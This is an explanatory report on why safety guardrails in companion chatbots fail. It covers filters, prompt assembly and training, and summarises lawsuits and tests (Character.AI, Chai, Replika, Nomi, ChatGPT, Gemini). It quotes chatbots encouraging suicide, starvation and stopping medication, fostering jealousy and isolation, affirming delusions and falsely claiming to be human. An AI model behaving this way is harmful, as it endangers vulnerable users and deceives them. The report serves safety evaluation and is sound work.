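# Why safety guardrails fail in companion chatbots, and how to test for it before release

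## Companion chatbots and the layers of their safety systems

A companion chatbot is a chatbot that a company designs for, or a person uses for, a continuing personal relationship such as friendship or romance. It runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from an enormous body of text how to continue a conversation. The same kind of program answers homework questions, but the companion adds a name, a temperament and some memory of earlier conversations. Companies also build guardrails around the model, which are any parts of the product meant to prevent harmful replies or respond to a user at risk. Guardrails sometimes fail. For example, Kentucky alleges in a lawsuit that characters on the app Character.AI encouraged users to harm or starve themselves, according to Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy*. To work out where a guardrail can fail, we first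 need to know what the system's parts are and what information each one receives.

Some products are built only for companionship. Replika, which the company Luka released in November 2017, offers a friend in its free version and a partner or spouse to subscribers. Nomi is similar. Character.AI and Chai instead host characters that users write and publish for others to talk to. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy protection in October 2026 and is looking for a buyer, but the service still runs, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*.

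Large platforms have also added companion characters to apps people already had. xAI has them in Grok, and Meta lets people create and share them across Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Meta engineers, describes the model behind Meta's characters in some detail.

Some people also treat general assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude as friends, although their makers sell them as tools. One child answered "ChatGPT is my friend" in the survey behind *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), by Common Sense Media, a US non-profit that studies children's media.

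A safety failure found in one kind of companion chatbot may not occur in another. *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms* (Wei, Zhang and Tyson, 2026) tested 16 character platforms with 5,000 questions. It notes that many such platforms run models with extra training for playing a persona and for less restricted dialogue, which may weaken the original model's guardrails. Someone who uses ChatGPT as a companion instead gets OpenAI's own model and safety training.

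### How many people use them

Surveys of teenagers give very different figures because they ask different questions. Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025) covered Americans aged 13 to 17. Of these, 72% had used AI companions, 52% used them at least a few times a month and 13% used them daily, according to CSBA's *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions*. A few months later, McClain, Anderson and colleagues surveyed 1,458 teenagers of the same ages for the Pew Research Center. Their *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) reported that 16% had used a chatbot for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice.

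The gap comes mostly from the definition. Common Sense Media asked about "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want", and Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025) points out that this included ChatGPT and Claude as well as Character.AI and Replika. Pew asked what teenagers used chatbots for. Pew's 12% is probably the better guide to how many rely on a chatbot emotionally, while Common Sense Media's 72% is closer to a measure of how many have tried software that could be used as a companion.

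Pew found that 59% of US teenagers use ChatGPT and 9% use Character.AI, according to Engadget's *Nearly one-third of teens use AI chatbots daily*. If 16% chat casually with a bot and only 9% use Character.AI at all, a fair part of that chat must take place elsewhere, probably on general assistants such as ChatGPT.

Younger children also discuss their troubles with AI. In March 2026 Common Sense Media surveyed 1,204 Americans aged 9 to 17. Of those who used AI, 37% had discussed feelings or personal problems with it, and a quarter of that group sometimes felt that it understood them better than most people do. Only 5% would go to a chatbot first with such problems, but the share was 16% among children who rated their happiness at 6 or lower out of 10. So the people who bring their troubles to a chatbot are not a random sample of its users, and a guardrail that works for the average user may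 still work badly for them.

The available figures for users of all ages come from the companies and count different things, so they should not be added together. Replika's founder, Eugenia Kuyda, said in August 2024 that it had more than 30 million users, a running total since launch. Mint puts Character.AI's active users at roughly 12 million in October 2026. CHAI, the company behind Chai, claims over a million daily users as of January 2025.

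### One message on its way through the product

Suppose an adult has talked with the same character every evening for two months and now types, "I did what we talked about." The message's path described below combines steps from several products, and individual apps leave some out.

The user has passed an age check, perhaps long ago. According to CHAI's *Safety Center*, the check uses either software that estimates from a selfie whether the person is over 18 or a government ID. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Character.AI announced its own age-assurance system in October 2025, along with the end of open-ended chat for under-18s. Weaker checks have been common. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, found that the companion services it examined relied on app-store ratings or the age users gave at signup, and that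 none had robust age assurance. Even a good check establishes only the user's age at the time, not who is using the phone later or whether an adult user is in crisis.

The next layer is the input filter, a content filter that checks the user's messages. A content filter is a classifier, a program separate from the chatbot that gives text a score, say from 0 to 1, for a category such as self-harm. The company picks a threshold, and when a message scores above it, the product refuses, swaps in a safer reply or shows a helpline. Simple filters look for keywords, as Character.AI's self-harm pop-up did in October 2024, according to TechRadar's *Character.AI institutes new safety measures for AI chatbot conversations*. A guard model is a filter that is itself a language model. It labels text according to a written policy supplied with the text, so the company can change the rules by editing the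 policy.

Recall and precision measure how well any such filter works. Recall is the share of real risks that it catches, and precision is the share of its alarms that are real. In an invented example, 1,000 of a million messages come from people in real danger, and a filter catches 900 of them, so its recall is 90%. If it also flags 1% of the harmless messages, it raises 9,990 false alarms, and its precision is only about 8%. Precision is this low because danger is rare in ordinary chat, so even a small error rate on harmless messages can produce far more false alarms than real ones. Lowering the alarm threshold raises recall but gives the review team more false alarms to check, while raising it reduces their work but leaves more people in danger unnoticed.

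None of this helps much with a message like "I did what we talked about." The sentence contains no risky word, and a filter that receives only the newest message can't determine what the user and the chatbot talked about. A filter that also received last night's messages might be able to.

If the message passes, the product assembles the prompt, the full text that the model processes before it writes. According to Nie and colleagues, Meta joins a system prompt (the company's standing instructions), the character instructions and the conversation history, in that order. The character instructions, called a character card, tell the model which person to play and describe that person's temperament and relationship to the user. Often another user wrote the card. Some apps add stored memories, which are short notes about the user or the fictional world. Character.AI's Lorebook, a beta feature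 from 2026, lets creators attach backstory that carries over from chat to chat, according to AI Engineer's *Conversational AI and interactive entertainment*.

All of it has to fit into the context window, the maximum amount of text the model can process at once. Two months of evening conversations may not fit, and the model can't use whatever the product leaves out. If last night's exchange is no longer in the prompt and no stored note mentions it, the model has no more access to it than the filter did. Assembling the prompt therefore limits the information the model can use to respond cautiously, even though it is not itself a guardrail.

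The model then writes its reply, and the guardrail at this point is its training. Safety training uses examples and rewards to make the model more likely to decline, redirect or answer with care. At Meta, safety examples go into the first stage, in which the model learns to imitate good answers. The second stage trains it on pairs of better and worse replies, which Nie and colleagues describe as a small patch for urgent safety and style problems. The last stage is reinforcement learning, with a reward based mainly on which replies human annotators ranked as more engaging. According to *Character.AI's Kaiju* (Ellis, 2025), a second-hand summary of the company's own post, Character.AI's models also go through several phases of safety training.

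Of all the automatic parts of the system, the model has the best chance of interpreting the message correctly, because it processes the whole assembled prompt. But training only changes how likely the model is to give a particular reply, without guaranteeing that it will follow a rule. The same prompt also contains instructions to stay in character, possibly as someone who adores the user.

An output filter may score the reply for harm before the user gets it. Meta's system rejects unsafe replies as well as unsafe prompts. Output filters work best when the harm is in the words themselves, as with sexual content or open encouragement of self-harm. A reply saying that the character is proud of the user will get a low score, which is right for nearly everyone who receives it, but only the earlier conversation would show what the praise was for. Some services had more basic gaps. eSafety found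 that Nomi and Chub AI, another character service, were not checking inputs and outputs across all the relevant models, and that Chai was not checking outputs across all of its models.

When a layer flags a message, the product can show a crisis banner or refer the case to a person. TechRadar's *Character.AI won't let its chatbots get romantic with teenagers anymore* describes a pop-up link to a suicide prevention line and a separate, more restricted model for teenagers, whom the app still admitted at the time. A banner depends on detection, so users won't see one if every filter misses their message.

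A human reviewer could read and understand the two months of conversation, but only if something sends it for review. Nie and colleagues give uncertain characters and reported characters as examples of cases for manual review, which suggests that Meta's reviewers mostly judge the character and not the state of the person talking to it. According to eSafety, Nomi and Chub AI had no dedicated safety or moderation staff. Companies also can't count on users to report problems. In Common Sense Media's 2026 survey, 17% of young chatbot users had come across something from a chatbot that they felt was not OK or not meant for their age, and only a third of those had told a trusted adult.

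### Why a companion is harder to guard than a search tool

Most of these parts suit a product that responds to requests. Nie and colleagues call the usual assistant an "omnipotent oracle", from which users expect knowledge and correct answers. When someone asks such an assistant for something dangerous, the danger is evident from the request, and refusing solves most of the problem.

Many people return to a companion chatbot every day and disclose things gradually. A user might mention a bad week at work, then their sleep some time later, and their medication a month after that. Each remark can fall below the safety system's threshold even though together they would worry a friend. Robb, of Common Sense Media, reports that a quarter of teenage companion users have shared personal information with one. An app that stores such information may have enough to recognise a decline that no single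 message reveals, but its guardrails may not use it for that purpose.

Users also expect loyalty. A refusal or a referral to a helpline is unremarkable from a search tool, but from a companion it can feel like a friend backing away. Companies have commercial reasons to keep these responses rare. Meta's annotators routinely flag false refusals, meaning refusals of normal requests, and the team tracks a preachy tone as a fault. Both are sensible to measure, since needless lecturing makes a chatbot a bad product. But they also discourage interrupting a conversation on weak evidence, which is the kind of evidence a chatbot gets when a user discloses something gradually.

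Finally, a companion chatbot can harm a user who never makes a request that breaks a rule. The relationship itself can cause harm, for instance when a character acts jealous of the user's friends or makes the user feel guilty for logging off. A filter that looks for prohibited content has no category for this relational harm.

Training can have the same narrow scope as the filter. Meta's reinforcement learning holds the conversation so far fixed and optimises only the final reply, so the engineers don't have to simulate whole conversations. Nie and colleagues report that this works well for engagement, their stated goal. However, this training step never scores how a long series of replies has affected the user.

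### What companies have disclosed

Meta has published a paper describing how it builds the prompt, the stages of training, and its use of filters on both prompts and replies. The paper's safety section does not state the filters' thresholds, how much of a conversation they receive, or what the user gets after a rejection.

CHAI says it scans every user message in real time for self-harm content, then refuses or substitutes a safer response and shows a notice referring the user to crisis services. This account is unaudited, and it seems to conflict with eSafety's finding that Chai, like Chub AI and Nomi, did not direct users to help when it detected self-harm in their prompts. The two accounts may both be true at different times. CHAI's page includes a passage for Australian users about complaining to eSafety, so the company may well have added the protocol after the regulator's inquiry, but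 nothing on the page confirms this.

Much of the detail about Character.AI comes from press reports of its features and from Ellis's summary, which mentions an optional classifier that scores the safety of inputs. Because the classifier is optional, the live app might not use it.

The rest of the path has to be inferred. Phrases like CHAI's "every user message" reasonably suggest that filters often judge messages one at a time, but they don't confirm it. Outsiders can mostly only guess how apps choose which memories to bring back and whether a filter ever receives them. This limits what outside tests can establish, because a researcher who types messages into an app sees only the final reply. If that reply is harmful, the researcher cannot tell from it whether a filter scored the message too low or the app had no filter at that point.

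## Documented cases and tests of unsafe recommendations

Most of what the public knows about harmful advice from companion chatbots comes from lawsuits, transcripts released by users or their families, and tests by outsiders. A complaint gives only one side's allegations. A transcript is better evidence of what the chatbot wrote, although it may omit earlier messages. A settlement ends a case without a court deciding whether the allegations are true. A court finding would be stronger evidence, but no court has found that a chatbot caused any of the deaths described below.

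Since outsiders see only the replies, any claim below about which layer failed is an inference from what the user and the chatbot wrote.

### Harmful replies that Replika users posted

Few harmful conversations lead to lawsuits, so users' complaints are a better source for the range of things that go wrong. In *The Dark Side of AI Companionship*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) collected six years of public posts from Reddit's Replika forum, up to March 2023. They extracted the text from users' screenshots, which gave them 35,390 conversation excerpts from 10,149 people. Two researchers coded a random sample of 2,000 excerpts and found harmful behaviour by Replika in 454 (23%). GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, then labelled the remaining excerpts using written definitions and examples.

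The final count was about 10,300 harmful excerpts, or 29% of the collection. GPT-4o must have flagged about 30% of the excerpts it reviewed, while the researchers flagged 23% of theirs. With a random sample of 2,000, chance is very unlikely to explain a gap that wide. GPT-4o probably applied the definitions more loosely than the researchers did, so the total is probably somewhat too high.

The definitions cover 13 behaviours in six groups. The percentages below are shares of the harmful excerpts, not of all conversations.

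| Group | Behaviours | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment and violence | Sexual misconduct, antisocial behaviour, physical aggression | 34.3% |
| Relational transgression | Disregard, control, manipulation, infidelity | 25.9% |
| False information | False or misleading claims, including claims about the chatbot itself | 18.7% |
| Verbal abuse and hate | Verbal abuse, biased opinion | 9.4% |
| Substance abuse and self-harm | Substance abuse, self-harm and suicide | 7.4% |
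| Privacy violations | Breaching the user's privacy or implying that it has done so | 4.1% |

Relational transgressions make up a quarter of the harmful excerpts, more than three times the combined share for drugs and self-harm. The most common type is disregard. In one excerpt, a user mentioned that their daughter had been bullied, and Replika changed the subject to it being Monday. In an example of control, a user asked whether to leave work early, and Replika said yes because the user would then have more time for it. A content filter would not catch either reply because neither contains prohibited content.

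Some behaviours in the other groups also depend on the relationship. Zhang and colleagues counted a sexual message as misconduct when, for example, the user had objected to it. A consenting adult might have paid for the same message, so a filter needs the user's earlier messages to distinguish the two cases.

Zhang and colleagues also sorted the harmful exchanges by who started them and how directly the chatbot took part. When Replika insults a user without provocation, the harm is in its own words, and an output filter has a fair chance of catching it. The harm is harder to catch when the user brings up something dangerous and Replika encourages it or lets it pass, a role the researchers call "enabler". One user disclosed a plan to die the next day, and part of Replika's answer was "just do your best, it'll all work out!" That reply is dangerous only because of the message it answers, so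 the guardrail has to evaluate the two together.

### Self-harm and suicide

In March 2023 a Belgian man in his thirties killed himself after six weeks of conversation with Eliza, a character on Chai. His widow gave the chat logs to the press. He had become extremely anxious about climate change, and Eliza reportedly encouraged his belief that he could give up his life in exchange for AI saving the planet. It also asked why, if he wanted to die, he hadn't done so sooner. His widow believes he would still be alive without these conversations. The logs are fairly direct evidence of what the chatbot wrote, but they can't establish that she is right.

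Since Eliza's question was explicit, both the model's safety training and any output filter appear to have failed. Chai's founder said afterwards that the app would show helpful text beneath unsafe topics. A journalist who then tested it still got harmful replies about suicide. Adding a notice beneath a reply does not stop the model from writing harmful replies.

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died in February 2024 after forming a romantic attachment to a Character.AI character. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. *No license required* (Hengesbach and Winters, 2026), a report by the US consumer groups U.S. PIRG Education Fund and the Consumer Federation of America, summarises the allegations. According to the family, the chatbot did not intervene or offer any resources when he shared suicidal thoughts. In his last message, he asked what would happen if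 he could come home right now, and the character answered, "Please do, my sweet king."

Taken alone, that final exchange reads as an affectionate conversation about coming home, so a filter that checked only those messages would probably miss the risk. The earlier disclosures offered a better chance to intervene. If the allegations are accurate, the input filter or the crisis response appears to have failed before the last message.

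In May 2025 a federal judge refused to dismiss the case. She was not prepared, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech that the First Amendment protects. The ruling did not decide any of the disputed facts. In January 2026 Character.AI agreed to settle the suit along with four other families' suits, as did Google, which had licensed the company's technology and rehired its founders. The parties did not immediately publish the terms.

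Another of those settlements concerned Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado who died in November 2023, less than three months after opening a Character.AI account. *Lawsuits Exposed How Chatbots Endanger Children* (Nhando, 2026) recounts her family's allegations that she became intensely dependent on a character named Hero, that the platform gave her parents no means of oversight, and that the chatbot failed to act when she shared suicidal thoughts. The last allegation again points to the crisis response. Better detection alone might not have been enough. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old ChatGPT user, allege that OpenAI's system flagged 377 of his messages but never ended a session.

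The Nomi transcripts of 2025 are a different kind of evidence because the user was not at risk. Al Nowatzki, a podcast host who deliberately explored how far chatbots would go, gave the press conversations in which his Nomi companion encouraged him to kill himself and suggested how. Nomi's developer said it did not want to censor the chatbot. The output filter seems to have been missing or very permissive, partly by choice. The transcripts are good evidence that the product could produce such replies, but Nowatzki steered the story towards them.

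Kentucky's suit against Character.AI, filed in January 2026 with many passages blacked out, contains similar material. Attorney General Russell Coleman filed the unredacted version on 7 October. According to The Straits Times' *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, US lawsuit alleges*, the state cites a transcript in which a chatbot encouraged a user who was considering self-injury. It also cites a March 2025 email in which a user told the company's help centre that a chatbot had turned aggressive and urged them to kill themselves.

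If the transcripts are accurate, safety training and output filtering both failed, because the chatbot itself wrote the harmful words. The email would mean that the company also had a user report to act on. But it's unclear whether anyone was pushing the chatbot towards such replies in the cited chats. Kentucky alleges that at least some of the users were children. Character.AI did not immediately respond to Reuters, which reported the filing, and Google denied any part in developing the products.

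#### How companions compare with general assistants

*Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* (Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues, 2025) compared 25 of the most-visited chatbots, 15 companions and 10 general assistants. One researcher played a teenager in three scenarios adapted from medical teaching cases, about suicidal thoughts, sexual assault and substance use. The researcher ran each scenario once with each chatbot, for a total of 75 conversations. Two paediatricians rated the transcripts without knowing which chatbot each one came from.

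| Paediatricians' rating | Companions (45 conversations) | General assistants (30 conversations) |
|---|---|---|
| Fully appropriate | 10 (22%) | 25 (83%) |
| Highest rating for empathy | 19 (42%) | 28 (93%) |
| Recognised the need for escalation of care | 18 (40%) | 27 (90%) |
| Referred the user to a specific resource | 5 (11%) | 22 (73%) |

The companions did worse even on empathy, a large part of what their makers sell. One chatbot told the simulated suicidal teenager to go ahead and added "I have no interest in your life", according to Science News' *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks*. Ratings were similar across the three scenarios, so the weakness wasn't confined to suicide.

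The 40 companion conversations without a referral suggest that the crisis response failed or didn't exist. Safety training was probably weak too, since most replies were less than fully appropriate. Missing written rules may be part of the explanation, because a guard model can't enforce a rule that nobody has written for it. Only 7 of the 15 companions had a public content policy that covered self-harm, compared with all 10 general assistants.

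The study is small, and its statistical test treats three conversations with the same chatbot as independent, which makes the difference look more certain than it is. The gaps are wide enough that companion chatbots as a group probably did worse in these scenarios. But each chatbot had only one conversation per scenario, so a single chatbot's result could easily change on a second try.

Large general assistants now seem to handle explicit statements of suicidal intent fairly well. For *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025), Common Sense Media researchers and psychiatrists at Stanford tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI on 13 mental health conditions, using teen accounts where these existed. When a tester plainly stated a wish to die in an isolated message, all four generally took it seriously and offered crisis resources. They performed much worse when symptoms emerged gradually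 over a longer conversation.

OpenAI objected that the assessment didn't reflect all of the company's safeguards, including crisis hotlines and notifications to parents, according to Education Week (2025). The objection is fair about notifications, which the testers explicitly left out, but it doesn't address their criticism of the replies themselves.

Mpathic, a Seattle company, reported a similar pattern in May 2026, with models handling explicit risk better than subtler signs. Fifty licensed clinicians designed its suicide benchmark, which put six major models through 300 role plays of 10 to 15 turns each. According to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest for safety and helpfulness combined, and GPT-5.2 stood out for avoiding harmful replies.

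Mpathic is a for-profit company that leading AI labs pay for advice on conversations like these. It therefore has a commercial interest in showing that the problem is measurable and unsolved, and some of the companies whose models it ranks may be its customers. Common Sense Media's independent result makes the general pattern more believable. The ranking of individual models deserves less trust, and developers may have updated the models since. The benchmark also tested general models, so it doesn't measure how the same models behave while playing a character in a companion app.

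### Food restriction

Kentucky's filing describes a chatbot that called a user who was unhappy with their looks "ugly as hell" and advised them to starve themselves. The state presents this as another failure of safety training and output filtering. The insult and the advice are both explicit, so an output filter that covers disordered eating should have been able to catch them.

The failures that Common Sense Media found in general assistants were less obvious. A tester told Meta AI that they sometimes vomited after eating, and it replied that this can be a sign of disordered eating. When the tester said they only had an upset stomach, Meta AI suggested seeing a healthcare provider to rule out stomach problems and dropped the subject of eating disorders. Denial is common in eating disorders, so safety training that stops working after one denial will miss many of the people who need it.

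Claude made a related mistake. When a tester wrote that eating caused pain, Claude treated this mainly as a digestive problem, gave practical suggestions about meals and urged them to see a doctor. It warned against trying to lose weight, but the conversation moved towards physical medicine. Common Sense Media found the same shift in all four assistants, which sometimes recommended a gastroenterologist when a mental health professional was the better choice.

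Mpathic built a separate benchmark for eating disorders, with some conversations in which the user presents the disorder as dieting, discipline or fitness. All six models did worse on it than on the suicide benchmark. Danielle Schlosser, Mpathic's co-founder and a licensed psychologist, told Axios that a model trying to be helpful "usually wants to agree with the user". Her example was a user asking for help planning an extremely low-calorie diet. An input filter that flagged such requests would raise many false alarms, since most people who ask about diets have no eating disorder.

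### Medication and drugs

Hengesbach and Winters report the most detailed public test of medication advice on a companion platform. A researcher searched Character.AI for therapists and psychiatrists and chose four therapists and one psychiatrist from among the most-used characters. She had one continuous conversation of roughly 100 to 200 messages with each. She posed as an adult with anxiety and depression who took an antidepressant and was unhappy with both the drug and the psychiatrist who prescribed it.

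The characters began cautiously. When the user first mentioned stopping the medication to one of the therapist characters, in the 48th message, it asked about side effects and whether she had spoken to her doctor. When she raised the idea again fifteen messages later, the therapist praised her honesty and bravery, then gave her a plan for coming off the drug. She mentioned that her psychiatrist thought the drug was good for her, and it told her, "Forget the professional advice for a moment."

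The psychiatrist character resisted for longer. It repeatedly warned her about changing medication without professional guidance, but about 90 messages after her first suggestion, it said it was proud of her and offered to talk through stopping. It eventually provided a plan too.

Several layers of protection appear to have failed. The process for reviewing characters failed because Character.AI's own rules forbid characters that give medical advice, yet all five were easy to find, and the two that gave plans had more than 12 million interactions between them. The characters' public descriptions also encouraged users to trust them. The psychiatrist, for example, was described as trained to diagnose and treat mental health conditions. The company warned users that the chat was fiction, but the more specific warning that the character was not a licensed professional disappeared once the conversation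 began. Finally, the model became less cautious, and no output filter stopped the plans.

In STAT's *I spent two hours telling a chatbot about mental health problems* (2025), Hengesbach describes asking the therapist character directly whether stopping was a good idea, after it had praised her decision to stop. It warned her again about the risks of stopping suddenly. The model could still produce the warning, but by then only when asked directly, and a user who has made up their mind may never ask.

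She writes that her experience isn't representative of chatbots in general. The other three characters in the test did not provide such a plan. Two out of five is still a poor result for popular characters on a large platform, but five conversations by one tester are far too few to estimate how often this happens.

Pennsylvania has sued Character.AI, alleging that some of its chatbots falsely presented themselves as licensed medical professionals.

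Similar allegations exist about general assistants. A 31-year-old woman in Seattle died of an epileptic seizure in February 2026, and her parents sued OpenAI that October. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged her to reduce her medication and drew up a several-week plan that ended with her taking none. If the allegations are true, the model's safety training failed on an explicitly medical request, even though no character card was involved.

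In the Replika excerpts collected by Zhang and colleagues, recreational drugs appear more often than self-harm, with 468 cases against 304. Many of the drug cases were role play, in which Replika brought drugs into the story or joined in when the user did. Outside a story, the same agreeable behaviour could be more dangerous. When one user wrote that they wanted to drink heavily, Replika answered, "It would be my pleasure to help you." A model trained to go along with stories needs to detect when a user has stopped telling one, and in some excerpts Replika apparently failed to do this.

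In one documented case, a 19-year-old American died of an overdose in May 2025 after several years of asking ChatGPT for advice about drugs. Published chat records include replies that encouraged dangerous use. The records suggest that safety training failed repeatedly, though they can't show what he would have taken without the advice.

### Violence

A Texas family sued Character.AI in December 2024 over conversations with their 17-year-old son, identified in court papers as J.F. When he complained about his parents' limits on screen time, a character alledgedly told him that it wasn't surprised to read of children killing their parents after years of abuse. The family also alleges that a character told him self-harm felt good. The message about killing parents didn't instruct J.F. to hurt anyone, so a filter that looked for threats or instructions could have missed it. Safety training should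 have prevented it, since no legitimate companion role requires sympathy for killing one's parents over screen time. The January 2026 settlements included litigation in Texas and left all the allegations undecided.

Physical aggression and antisocial behaviour make up 18% of the harmful Replika excerpts, mostly in scenes that user and chatbot acted out together. Some users provoked these scenes deliberately, and one popular challenge on the forum was to hand Replika an imaginary weapon and see what it did. Such scenes are weak evidence that the chatbot encourages real violence. In a more worrying excerpt, a user asked whether it was all right to hit their brother with a belt, and Replika did not object. A filter would need both the question and the answer to detect the problem, as in the case of the user who planned to die the next day.

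Failures to prevent violence can also occur after successful detection. Months before the February 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, OpenAI had banned the perpetrator's account.

### Sexual content with minors

The families of Sewell Setzer and Juliana Peralta allege that Character.AI chatbots engaged their children in sexually explicit and abusive conversations. This kind of content should be comparatively easy for an output filter to detect. But the filter's threshold has to depend on the user's age, because a platform may allow an adult romantic scenes that it must never allow a 13-year-old. If the allegations are true, the platform probably either didn't know the users' ages or didn't apply strict enough rules to children.

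Replika, an early example, reserved erotic role play for adult subscribers, but users on the forum, including minors and people who wanted only a friend, reported unwanted sexual advances. Some advances continued after the user had refused. Sexual misconduct accounts for 16% of the harmful excerpts, second only to false information. After an outcry, Replika shut the feature down in early 2023 and restored it for selected users a month later. Restricting the feature to one group evidently hadn't kept the model from behaving the same way with others.

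Brewster and colleagues examined 15 companion sites in 2025. Only 5 had a standard process for verifying age, and asking users to enter a date of birth counted as one.

Sometimes the rules themselves are unsafe. In August 2025, journalists revealed that Meta's internal rules seemed to let its chatbots talk romantically with under-18s. A filter or training process that implemented such a policy correctly could still allow the harm. Meta said it would retrain its chatbots, as an interim change, to avoid inappropriate romantic topics with teenagers.

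### Withdrawal from family

Juliana Peralta's family alleges that Hero used role play and affirmation to isolate her from them, according to Nhando. Sewell Setzer's family also says he became more withdrawn as he confided in a chatbot. Neither claim depends on a single shocking message. If the character encouraged withdrawal gradually, the missing guardrail is one that tracks how the relationship changes over weeks.

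The Replika excerpts contain many small examples. In some, the chatbot expressed jealousy when users mentioned their human relationships, or said it would do anything to make them stay. Zhang and colleagues argue that such messages could lead people to spend time with the chatbot instead of with friends and family. They didn't measure whether this happened, and screenshots can't show it. People who are already withdrawing may also spend more time on a companion app because they have fewer people to talk to. Both could be true in a case like Juliana's.

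### Support for delusions

Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old American, killed himself in October 2025 after long conversations with Google's Gemini. In a 2026 lawsuit, his father alleges that Gemini convinced his son that he was on a secret mission to free his sentient AI wife and that federal agents were after him. He also alleges that Gemini led his son to attempt a mass-casualty attack near Miami International Airport. Gemini is a general assistant, but by the father's account it had become a romantic partner. If that account is right, the failure lies in the model's safety training and in the lack of any effective check on the whole conversation, since much of a delusional story looks like fiction when a filter evaluates each message separately.

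Common Sense Media's testers saw a milder version of this in Gemini's teen product. A tester described symptoms of psychosis, then claimed to have built a tool that could predict the future and to be receiving messages nobody else got. Gemini called the tool "truly remarkable" and asked how it worked. In another conversation, ChatGPT treated a delusional relationship with a celebrity as ordinary relationship distress and offered calming exercises. Neither chatbot identified the user's possible need for urgent psychiatric care.

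In the same assessment, testers told both Claude and Meta AI about difficulty concentrating and a sudden plan to leave school. Claude connected the plan with an impulsive tattoo the tester had mentioned earlier, expressed more concern as the conversation went on and urged the tester to talk to an adult. Meta AI endorsed the break and asked where the tester would go first. The conversations weren't identical, but they were similar enough to suggest that the models' training accounted for much of the difference. Claude evidently used the earlier messages, so missing the pattern isn't an unavoidable limitation of the technology. This also casts doubt on Common Sense Media's explanation that chatbots process messages somewhat independently.

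Meta's companion characters have also supported false beliefs about themselves. "Big sis Billie" repeatedly told Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man who had been having episodes of confusion, that she was a real woman, and invited him to visit her in New York. He fell on his way there in March 2025 and later died of his injuries. His family released the chats. The character appears to be part of the failure, because it insisted it was human, and knowing it was a chatbot might have protected him. An invitation to visit would not ordinarily trigger a filter for violence or self-harm.

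### Why the record gives no rate of harm

These cases establish that chatbots have given dangerous advice, at least where transcripts exist, but we can't use them to estimate how often it happens. A case becomes public when someone finds the conversation, thinks it important and is willing to sue or speak to a journalist. Ordinary conversations almost never become public this way, and neither do harmful ones that nobody finds. The public cases could therefore be anything from a small fraction to most of the harmful conversations that have taken place.

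The Replika collection is large but has the same problem, because its 10,149 users chose which screenshots to post, and people tend to share what is funny, touching or shocking. Replika had over 10 million users worldwide. The 29% figure is therefore the share of harmful excerpts among those that users posted to one forum, and the share across all Replika conversations could be far lower. The data also end in March 2023, before several later generations of language models were released.

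Testers can calculate a failure rate because they know how many conversations they ran, such as Brewster's 75, but they also decide what those conversations contain. Hengesbach, posing as a patient, wanted to find out how far a chatbot character would go, and kept returning to her dissatisfaction with the medication. This is a reasonable way to find a weakness, and a real patient who wants to stop a drug might be just as persistent. But the result's relevance to ordinary use depends on how many real users resemble her fictional patient, and nobody outside the companies has good figures on that. Chatbots can also answer the same message differently each time, so running each scenario once may miss a failure or make a rare one look typical.

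Causation is even harder to establish when a user dies. Suicide usually has several causes, and people in distress may turn to a chatbot because they are already at risk. Suppose, as an invented example, that an app has 10 million adult users and that 10 in every 100,000 would die by suicide in a given year whether or not they used it, for a total of 1,000 deaths. Some of those people would have discussed suicide with the chatbot, and a search of their logs would probably find some terrible replies even if none had changed the outcome. The logs could look much the same if the app had caused 50 more deaths or prevented 50.

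A transcript can make it more or less plausible that a chatbot influenced a user's actions. A chatbot that argued against a user's reasons for living is more likely to have influenced them than one that failed to show a helpline, and the timing matters too. But families and courts have to judge what that person would have done without the chatbot, and a transcript can't show this. Because the five families settled in January 2026, no court has tested their evidence at trial.

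Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School, who studies how people interact with AI, told Science News that it would be useful to know whether the average teenager is at risk or whether the upsetting examples are extreme exceptions. Researchers would need a random sample of real conversations to find out how often chatbots give harmful replies, and only the companies can draw one. They would also have to follow the users afterwards to learn how often those replies injure someone.

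## How content filters classify a message, and what they miss

Companies use content filters to automatically search users' conversations for signs of danger. Outsiders know more about how these filters work than about most guardrails, because several developers publish or sell theirs. OpenAI's moderation service is a convenient example because its documentation is public.

### From text to action

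An app sends OpenAI's moderation service a user's message or a chatbot's reply. According to OpenAI's documentation, the service returns a separate score for each category of its policy, including violence, sexual content involving minors, self-harm in general, the intention to self-harm and instructions for it. It also returns one overall flag, which is true if the service flags any category.

The app then needs a rule that turns the scores into a decision. *OpenAI Moderation*, the documentation for a Mozilla.ai tool that uses the service, describes a simple one, which rejects a text if the highest of its 13 category scores exceeds a threshold or if OpenAI's own flag is true. Suppose "I want to die" scores 0.94 for self-harm intent, 0.90 for self-harm in general and 0.02 for violence. With a threshold of 0.5, the tool would reject it. "I did what we talked about" might score 0.01 in every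 category and pass.

Scoring a message does not by itself change the conversation. A developer can request scores along with a chatbot's reply, but OpenAI warns that the model "still generates normally" and that the developer should review the scores before showing the reply to anyone. An app with an accurate filter could therefore still deliver a harmful reply if its code doesn't act on the score.

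A guard model writes a verdict, usually "safe" or "unsafe" with the name of a category, instead of a list of scores. Its policy can be edited, which should suit companion apps because a company could add rules about jealousy or guilt-tripping within a day. But the model may have learned its original categories so thoroughly that it applies new ones badly.

### Moving the threshold

No threshold separates dangerous messages from harmless ones perfectly, because their scores overlap. "This commute makes me want to die" could easily score higher than a calm message from someone with a suicide plan. Lowering the threshold catches more of the calm messages but also flags more harmless complaints.

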